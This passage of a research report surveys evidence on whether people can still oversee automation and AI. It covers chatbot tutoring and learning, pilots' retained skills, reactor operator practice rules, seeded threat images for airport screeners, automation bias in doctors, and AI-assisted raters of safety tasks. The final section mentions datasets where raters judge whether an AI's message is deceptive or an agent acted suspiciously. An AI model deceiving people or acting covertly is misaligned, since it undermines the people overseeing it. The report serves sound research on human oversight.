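*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to ordinary learning, with nearly a thousand high school students. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, it took place at a large school in Turkey, in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Students practised with their notes and textbook alone, with a chatbot resembling ordinary ChatGPT, or with a version designed to guide them without giving the answer. They then took an exam without any of these resources.

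The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had never had AI. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the loss on the exam. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that it produced no detectable gain either. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools taught students a great deal. The students' own impressions were also misleading, since those with the ordinary chatbot felt they had learned as much as their classmates.

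The tutor may have done less harm partly because it had the correct solutions built in, and not only because it gave hints. The ordinary chatbot solved the problems correctly only about half the time, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. Its method was wrong in 42% of cases and its arithmetic in 8%. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of hints from the benefit of accurate information. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which reduces one source of harm but also makes copying more attractive.

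Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that in a later experiment with chess learners, AI help on demand reduced learning, and the difference was still there weeks after training ended. Learners said they knew relying on the help was bad for them, but they used it anyway when a position was difficult.

### Learners who gained from AI

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced agents improved the most. The assistant had been trained on successful conversations, so new workers could pick up the habits of skilled ones from it.

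To find out whether workers had merely become dependent on the AI assistant, the researchers looked at outages, when its suggestions unexpectedly stopped. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes these outages as a natural experiment, and they work much like an unaided test. During them, workers who had used the assistant remained more productive than they had been before it arrived. This is evidence of lasting learning in real jobs, over a much longer period than any of the laboratory sessions. However, it comes from one company and one kind of work, and the outages were unplanned, so the comparison may not be clean.

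Other studies of learners found benefits or no harm. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who received no help. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites an experiment in which access to a code generator did not harm learning among 69 children aged 10 to 17.

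Tsipursky suggests that feedback explains the difference. A support agent adapts a suggestion, sees how the customer reacts and soon handles another case, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. This fits the patterns among the Trio learners and the results from the Turkish school, but no experiment has varied feedback alone. The safest conclusion is that AI harms learning when it replaces practice and can help when it explains or demonstrates. Many people who could use it either way let it replace the practice.

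### Producing an answer and finding a fault

Nearly all of these tests required people to do a task themselves, such as solving an equation or helping a customer, whereas an evaluator judges finished work. The two abilities overlap, since someone who can solve an equation can often check a solution by solving it again. But people can also recognise errors in work they couldn't have produced, as readers do with novels, and people who produce good work can still overlook mistakes in someone else's. Even the support agents' success during outages doesn't show that they could have spotted a bad suggestion.

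The debugging questions in the Trio experiment come closest to evaluation because learners had to find an error in code they had not written. In one question, the code incorrectly opened a "nursery", the structure that Trio uses to manage running tasks. To find the error, learners had to know what correct code would look like and follow what this code would do. A person reviewing AI-written code has to do the same.

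A debugging question is easier than a review in one important way, because the learner knows that something is wrong, while a reviewer usually doesn't and most of the work may be fine. The quiz did not mix correct code with the faulty code, so it could not measure false alarms. Like any test taken without AI, it also could not show whether people defer to the AI. The evidence is mixed, because Shen and Tamkin consider code reading necessary for verification too, and the AI group's deficit was smallest there.

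A better experiment would randomly assign people to learn with or without AI, wait several weeks, and then give them an unlabeled mixture of correct and faulty code. Comparing the two groups' catch rates and false-alarm rates would show whether learning with AI had affected their ability to evaluate code or only their ability to write it.

Another open question is whether evaluators need to have done the work themselves. Gan (2026) argues in *Execution and Evaluation* that much of their judgement comes from junior work, where people make mistakes and learn what a correct result requires. If that's right, automating junior work also removes the training that evaluators need. But the two programmers who let the AI write their code and then questioned it until they understood the code had the highest average score of any group. Two people are too few to show that this method works in general,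 but if it does, organisations could teach people to check work without having them do it first.

### How late a shortage would appear

Gan uses a simple equation to express the delay between a fall in recruitment and a shortage of senior evaluators:

S₍ₜ₊₁₎ = (1 − δ)Sₜ + μN₍ₜ₋L₎

S is the number of senior evaluators, δ is the share who leave each year, N is the number of people entering the profession, μ is the share of entrants who eventually become senior, and L is how many years they take to do so. The number of people who become senior this year therefore depends on how many entered L years ago.

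A headcount of experienced staff is a poor warning of falling recruitment because it starts to drop only when the smaller intakes finish training. Suppose a profession has a stable 1,000 senior evaluators, training takes ten years, and 3.3% of seniors leave each year, a rate from Gan's illustrative scenario. If recruitment halves today, the number of seniors stays at 1,000 for ten years and falls below 900 only in year 17. If the profession restores recruitment immediately at that point, the number still falls for another ten years, to about 780, because everyone already in training comes from the smaller intakes.

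The equation describes the number of people, on the assumption that they are as skilled as their predecessors. If entrants also learn less because AI does their practice work, the quality of evaluators declines after a similar delay, even if recruitment never falls. Gan states that the prediction of a delayed fall in the supply of evaluators remains untested.

A fall in hiring would be an earlier signal, but its cause is hard to identify. Gan cites payroll data showing that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms, beginning in late 2022. Another study found that junior employment at firms adopting generative AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms, mainly because the adopting firms hired fewer people. However, the jobs most exposed to AI are often the easiest to do from home. When researchers account for remote work, the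 apparent effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply and often disappears. Gan's own test found no clear effect on young workers, but it could not measure hiring directly.

Changes in how people practise could appear even sooner. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less often and lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often, but they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. If those reports are accurate, developers still fix the bugs but do less of the close reading that might teach them to find bugs without AI.

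Students may be making a similar change. The education think tank FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a 2026 study of an online mathematics platform. Over nearly three years, students' behaviour changed on problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot but not on graphing problems, and the change disappeared when someone supervised them. The researchers could not see whether students were using AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts in elite skill formation practised differently from earlier ones, but it could not establish that AI was the cause either.

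Practice records show only that people are practising less, and some may not need the practice. Testing each year's trainees without AI would measure the skill itself, years before they become senior. It would also require far fewer trainees than the number of procedures required to monitor colonoscopies. Comparing two cohorts of about 30 trainees each would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the Trio experiment. Detecting an effect half that size with the same probability would take about 115 trainees per cohort. An organisation would need to keep the test equally difficult each year and allow for changes in whom it recruits.

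A test of how well people work without AI would need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter instructions in the second pilot lowered that only to about 25%, and the researchers later changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check that people weren't using AI.

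## Pilots, reactor operators and airport screeners

Pilots, nuclear reactor operators and airport screeners have worked alongside automation for decades. Their employers and regulators can't assume that someone who supervises a machine could still do the task without it, so they test people in simulators, set minimum amounts of practice, and insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners inspect. Some of these checks are easier than the real job.

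### Which flying skills last

On a modern airliner, an autopilot steers, a computer follows the planned route, and an alerting system reports faulty instruments. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) used a simulator to test what 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots could still do without this help. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flight time.

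The pilots had retained their hand-flying skills well. Only two said they practised at least sometimes with the autopilot and related aids all switched off, yet flying by hand caused no significant increase in errors during the arrival or the approach. With so few pilots, a modest increase could have gone undetected. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 4 of 48 assignments with the autopilot on, and in 7 and 11 of 48 in the two conditions without it.

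The pilots had retained their navigation skills less well. When they had to use radio beacons instead of the computer, only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but they made mistakes because they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

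The part of the experiment closest to evaluating AI output involved false instrument readings. The researchers secretly disabled the alerting system and then introduced three faults.

| False reading | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Strayed from altitude or heading, or neared a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
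| Heading | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed a problem, but 12 of the 16 still followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were working. A test that scored only whether pilots noticed a problem would have missed this error. Pilots who said they practised such failures in their airline's training did no better than the rest.

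The experiment had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't show how much their skills had declined. They had probably once been competent, since all of them reported considerable early training in radio navigation. The researchers had told the co-pilot not to point out problems, so a real crew would probably have done better.

An older experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues found the same pattern. They trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots kept their control skills but became significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of position and recognising abnormal situations. Evaluating AI output relies on the same kind of mental skills, so it may also need frequent practice.

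About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings. The researchers suspect that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the ability to do it themselves. If that's right, measuring attention during routine work could reveal the loss of skill earlier than a failed test would. However, some pilots may be less attentive in every setting, including a simulator. With 16 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

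### Recent practice and total experience

Two larger studies found that recent practice predicts manual flying better than total experience does. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested airline pilots on a demanding hand-flown exercise in a Boeing 737 simulator. Total flying hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their airspeed more steadily on the approach (a correlation of −0.44 between practice and variation in speed).

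Ebbatson tested dozens of measures, so chance alone would have produced a few significant results. The airspeed result is one of the strongest, and it matters because other researchers have linked poor speed control to accidents.

Ebbatson also tried to predict examiners' ratings from recorded data, including how the pilots moved the controls. Accurate predictions would let an airline monitor skill without calling pilots in for a test. The model matched the examiners' ratings about 90% of the time, but it identified only 75% of the pilots they had rated merely tolerable. Even that figure is probably too high, because Ebbatson tested the model on the same pilots used to build it.

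In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly similar approaches by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total experience or time since flight school. But airlines had not assigned pilots to long-haul or short-haul work at random, and long-haul pilots get fewer landings as well as more hours on autopilot. The study is therefore better evidence that practice matters than that automation caused the lack of practice.

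Organisations that rely on experienced evaluators may learn little about their current skill from their years of service. The amount of unaided work an evaluator has done recently is probably a better guide, and it is easy to count if somebody keeps the records.

### How often do pilots fly by hand?

After noticing an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). It asked airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights when the workload was low.

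Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA could not tell whether pilots were flying by hand more often. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016) examined nine randomly selected airlines. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this figure.

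Asking pilots how much they flew by hand would not have been a reliable substitute for testing them. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, tested how well airline pilots flew using only basic instruments. According to the Inspector General, 80% of the 30 pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Yet the group's average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a scale where 4 was a pass.

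Formal evaluations had a similar weakness, because the rules allowed pilots to use automation during them. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most people "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the chance of a graded mistake. Those pilots could pass without showing they could fly the manoeuvres by hand.

The auditors also wanted measurable standards for how well pilots monitor the automation. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training.

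Since then, the FAA has strengthened training more than measurement. Its rules have required airlines since 2019 to train pilots in simulators to fly arrivals and departures by hand, recover from stalls, and fly without reliable airspeed readings. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encouraged pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time. It also advised airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for the number.

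The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is not binding, states that every pilot should be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually and that airlines should identify suitable opportunities to practise. With FAA funding, the research organisation MITRE surveyed airlines on what they had done about the 2017 advice and what data they had used to check whether it worked. Much of that survey would have been unnecessary if airlines had regularly reported this information.

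### Minimum shifts for reactor operators

According to Gan and Gan, US nuclear regulations require a licensed reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before working alone again. Every licensed operator also takes an operating test each year and practises responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

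The shift minimum can act as a leading indicator because it lets supervisors see a loss of practice before anyone makes an error. The minimum is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about a ninth of full-time work, so operators can meet it while spending most of their time on other tasks. Supervisors can also count shifts exactly, which avoids the statistical problem that made individual endoscopists hard to monitor.

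However, a shift spent watching a plant run smoothly counts toward the quota as much as one spent handling a fault. If Bainbridge was right that monitoring doesn't preserve the skills needed to take over, an operator could meet the quota every quarter and still get worse at emergencies. The annual test and the practice of abnormal events are meant to cover that weakness. Equivalent rules for AI evaluators would need both a minimum number of cases judged without AI and a regular test on rare faults. Gan and Gan calculate the minimum from the share of errors that people must be able to catch.

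Simulator tests can also overstate how well people would cope with a surprise. The Inspector General cites a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced some abnormal events that followed the predictable scripts common in airline training, and others that came without warning, as they would on a real flight. The researchers concluded that what pilots learn from the scripts may not carry over well to real flights. Reactor operators who know the day of their annual test can likewise expect something to go wrong.

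### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners are tested during their normal work, without knowing exactly when. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to stop the bag, the software reveals that the weapon was fictitious. Some researchers propose seeding the work of AI agents with flaws in the same way.

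The method provides both rates needed to calculate sensitivity. The catch rate is the share of fictitious weapons that the screener detects. The false-alarm rate is close to the share of all other bags that the screener stops, because almost none of those bags contain a real weapon. US officers found 6,678 firearms at airport checkpoints in 2024, about seven for every million passengers.

Seeding also produces data much faster than waiting for real errors. By the formula used earlier for colonoscopies, detecting a fall in a screener's catch rate from 80% to 70% takes about 290 fictitious weapons before the fall and 290 after. If one bag in a hundred contains a fictitious weapon and the screener views 400 bags a shift, collecting each set takes a little over 70 shifts. That is still slow, but a single Polish endoscopist would have needed nearly five years for each period.

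Seeding complicates the measurement because it makes targets less rare, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched cluttered, luggage-like images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found the same effect in newly trained US airport screeners.

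Signal detection theory explains how this can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose that a screener wants to make as few mistakes as possible and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. The best threshold is then:

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

Here p is the share of bags that contain a weapon. The reviewer from the earlier example has a d′ of 2.12. If half of the bags contain a weapon, the best threshold gives this reviewer a catch rate of 86%. If one in ten does, the best catch rate falls to 51%, and if one in a hundred does, to 13%.

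Real screeners know that missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag for nothing, so they are more willing to stop a bag. To keep the catch rate at 86% when one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, a screener would have to treat a miss as 99 times worse than a false alarm. At seven weapons per million bags, a miss would have to count as more than 100,000 times worse. Few people are likely to set their thresholds exactly by the formula, but it shows why telling reviewers to be careful may not be enough once errors become very rare.

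Threat image projection therefore changes the performance it measures. The blood-cell experiment suggests that screeners who see a fictitious weapon in one bag in a hundred will probably stop more real weapons too. This is a good reason to use the software, but the catch rate it records applies only while it keeps inserting fictitious weapons. An organisation that seeded errors for one month a year would learn only how its reviewers perform in that month.

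The score also predicts the detection of real weapons only if the fictitious ones look as convincing and are as hard to find. A screener who has learned to recognise the stored images can score well without being good at finding anything new. Covert tests, in which investigators carry real or replica weapons through a checkpoint, provide an independent check. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got banned items through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. That result can't be compared directly with a screener's score, because the investigators also hid items on their bodies and tested the whole checkpoint. But it shows that good scores on projected images would not have been enough to establish that the checkpoints worked.

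### Test samples in clinical laboratories

Clinical laboratories face a similar problem. For most regulated tests in the United States, an outside body sends each laboratory five samples three times a year without disclosing the correct results. Staff must test them the same way they test patients' samples, and the laboratory usually passes if it gets at least four right.

Five samples can reveal only a serious problem. A laboratory that gets one result in five wrong would still pass about 74% of the time, and one that gets two in five wrong would pass about a third of the time. Regulators partly make up for this by repeating the test and looking for consecutive failures.

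Staff also usually know which samples are tests, even though they don't know the answers. Hansen, Caudill and Boone studied whether this matters in *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985) by having drug treatment centres send prepared samples to 13 laboratories as if they came from patients. Individual laboratories missed cocaine in anywhere from none to all of the samples that contained it. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they recognised as tests than with routine ones.

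This problem would be worse for AI evaluators, because much of their job is deciding how closely to look. A reviewer who recognises a test case will probably read it more carefully than the cases before it. Test cases should therefore arrive through the normal queue, in the normal format, and rarely enough that reviewers don't come to expect them.

### Competence under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is less specific than the reactor rules. Article 14, which covers the design of high-risk systems, requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26, which covers the organisations using those systems, requires that overseers have competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a minimum amount of unaided practice, a regular test, or a procedure for returning to the job after a long break.

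Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. Gan and Gan cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that the bias affects experts too and that training and instructions had not prevented it. An organisation that teaches its overseers about the bias every year would still have to test them, for example with seeded errors, to find out whether they accept wrong advice.

Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard that regulators could adopt. Gaube, Langer and colleagues write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood. They define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. That is the right goal, but measuring harm would reveal failing oversight only after the harm had occurred.

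Competent overseers also need enough time. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that Article 14 presumes reviewers can examine what they approve, whatever the volume. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A yearly test with generous time limits would not detect failures caused by time pressure, so an organisation should also record how long its reviewers spend on each case.

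Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

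## Radiologists and physicians shown wrong AI advice

Researchers measure automation bias by showing people wrong advice. Much of this work involves doctors, though people who rate the safety of AI outputs show the same bias. In the standard experiment, doctors judge a series of cases with advice from an AI system, or advice they believe comes from one. The researchers make some of the advice wrong without saying which. The correction rate is the doctors' accuracy on the cases with wrong advice.

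The best baseline for a correction rate is how well the same doctors judge the same cases without advice, since they would get some wrong anyway. Many experiments instead compare wrong advice with correct advice, which exaggerates the harm. If doctors are right 70% of the time alone, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice, the wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points, but the comparison with correct advice gives a difference of 35.

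### Errors of omission and commission

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in computerised cockpits for both kinds of automation bias. These are errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong instruction without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it.

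Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events on their gauges and map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their instruments were always right.

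Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Their overall accuracy was still higher, at 89% instead of 84%, because the aid was usually right. They underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so a survey of their trust would have made them look more careful than they were.

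Omission errors are easy to overlook in medicine, because the doctor has no bad suggestion to reject. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. Their eyes also rested on those images less often and for less time, which suggests that they searched less, rather than simply seeing the cancer and dismissing it.

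### The mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known medical experiment of this kind. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

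| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Implied d′, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column gives d′ calculated from the published averages. A correct rating despite a wrong suggestion counts as a catch, and a wrong rating despite a correct suggestion counts as a false alarm. The true values could be higher, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong category counts as having missed the error.

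The inexperienced radiologists rejected good suggestions about as often as they corrected bad ones. The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many bad suggestions as the inexperienced group but rejected good ones at nearly the same rate. Experience therefore seems to have helped them tell good suggestions from bad without making them more suspicious overall.

Most of the radiologists would have done better by copying the AI, whose suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 mammograms. Going by the averages in the table, inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% correctly, moderately experienced ones 64% and very experienced ones 71%. But the experiment included no unaided readings, so it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves.

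The scoring was also strict, because a rating one category off counted as wrong even if it would not have changed the patient's care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors, avoids this by grouping categories that lead the doctor to the same next step. It also counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, which helps separate deference from other mistakes.

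### Physicians advised by language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

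Physicians who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both scores include the three cases on which the groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference between the groups is the benefit of correct advice.

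*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) used an AI system's own mistakes and compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without the system. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and the pathologists got only 26 of those 120 (22%) right. That correction rate is about as low as the inexperienced radiologists' rate, but comparing it with the pathologists' unaided diagnoses can change how it is interpreted.

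However, most of these errors were not caused by deference. The pathologists' diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer 93 times. In 81 of those cases they had also been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 they had been right. The published counts imply that they were right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so they gave up at least three in ten of their correct answers. Across the whole trial, 477 wrong diagnoses became right with the AI, while 32 correct ones became less accurate.

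*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) also used a model's own errors. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing the model's answer with passages from the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer before deciding whether to change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice.

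In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The sample is small, and the researchers did not control how convincing the citations looked. Physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more inclined to see support for the model's. Still, most oversight schemes call for reviewers to check answers against their sources, and here that check often gave physicians false reassurance.

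### How far expertise protects

In a study of brain scans, wrong AI advice swayed less experienced readers but not the most experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI when the software had marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. The study had only nine readers, and this result covers only false alarms. A senior reader can dismiss a marked spot by looking at it closely, but finding an aneurysm that the AI failed to mark requires searching the whole scan.

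The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify independently. Experience probably protects best where an expert can check the answer quickly, and such cases may become less common as AI takes on harder work. Even in the mammography experiment, radiologists with more than 15 years of experience on average corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

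Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attributed much of the problem to attention, in both experts and novices. People monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice does not prevent this. A radiologist who does well in a quiet test session may therefore do worse on a busy ward.

### Training, warnings and explanations

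Both groups in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained physicians remained vulnerable, but not whether the training helped. Testing that would require a comparison with physicians who had not taken the course.

Skitka compared kinds of training in a second experiment with 144 students. Those who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or having a second person watch the instruments. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

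The 2010 review concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. These results fit that conclusion only if "prevent" means "eliminate". The best-trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, but cutting such errors by a third is worthwhile. Training may have failed to reduce omissions because an instruction on the screen reminds people to check it, and they get no reminder when no instruction appears.

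Explaining the AI's advice has not solved the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers usually did not improve when a model's response was biased, and showing them its reasoning did not help. The physicians were more likely to rate these responses as neutral or poor, so some probably sensed something was wrong.

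Teaching people about AI may also miss part of the reason they follow wrong advice. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Gaube and colleagues ran an earlier experiment in which they gave participants human-written advice but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice.

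Dratsch suggested other safeguards in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), such as showing the AI's confidence level and making doctors feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment did not test these safeguards.

### Error rates in experiments and in clinics

The advice was wrong in 30% of the main mammography cases and in half of the cases given to one group in Pakistan. The pathology system was wrong about 2% of the time. Researchers choose high error rates to get enough wrong advice to measure its effect, but *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that the mammography figures can't be applied directly to practice, partly because of the high error rate.

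Frequent errors probably make people more alert. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, although they still did worse than people working without it. Doctors may therefore defer more to a reliable clinical system than they did in these experiments.

Planted errors may, however, make wrong advice look more harmful than it is, because researchers can attach them to cases that a doctor would easily get right. The pathology system's real mistakes were mostly on cases that the pathologists also got wrong. Researchers have no good way to convert a laboratory correction rate into a clinical one without a study that varies both the error rate and the difficulty of the cases.

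Rare errors also change what counts as good performance, because a doctor who overrides the AI will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Human review makes the final answers more accurate than the AI alone only if:

e × k > (1 − e) × f

Here e is the AI's error rate, k is the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and f is the share of its correct answers that the doctor makes wrong. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the doctor corrects a fifth of its errors, the review improves accuracy only if the doctor makes fewer than about 1% of the correct answers wrong. A hospital that rewarded only a high correction rate could make its diagnoses worse. But missing a cancer may do far more harm than a false alarm, so a hospital might reasonably accept some loss of overall accuracy to catch more cancers.

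### Using wrong advice as a warning

A hospital can run this test before it introduces a tool, using past cases with known diagnoses so that no patient is at risk. It could compare versions of the display, for example with and without citations, and reject one that makes doctors defer more often to wrong advice.

Monitoring deference after the tool is in use takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 45% to 30%, a hospital would need about 160 wrong-advice cases before the fall and 160 after. Collecting 160 natural errors would take about 7,000 cases at the pathology system's error rate. If the hospital planted errors instead, it would have to keep their frequency and difficulty constant, or it could mistake the effect of a changed test for a change in the doctors' behavior.

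The result measures how much doctors defer on the day of the test, not how well they would work without the AI. Chanda and colleagues' procedure could track both, because each physician answered alone before seeing the advice. A hospital could repeat it every year with new cases of equal difficulty, using the first answers to check whether unaided skill was falling and the revisions to check whether deference was growing. Answering first may make people less willing to defer, so the test could underestimate deference in clinics where doctors see the AI's suggestion as soon as they open a case.

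## Raters helped by AI to judge safety tasks

AI developers rely on paid raters to judge whether a model's message is deceptive, whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a statement is true. Most of these raters are not specialists, and AI can now help them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested whether that help makes raters better at catching an AI's mistakes. They recruited 416 people online, who made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. Three people judged each item without AI help, three with one kind of help and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's joint answer.

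The items came from eight datasets. In one, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. In another, they judged whether an AI's final message in a conversation was deceptive, and in a third, whether an AI agent did something suspicious during its assigned work. The rest include factual and cultural questions, logic puzzles, and pairs of replies from which raters had to pick the one a user had preferred. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the AI made plenty of mistakes for raters to find.

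For the first kind of help, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order, and raters couldn't see which was the model's top choice. For the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks. It filled in its high-confidence answers, which raters could change, and left the other subtasks to them.

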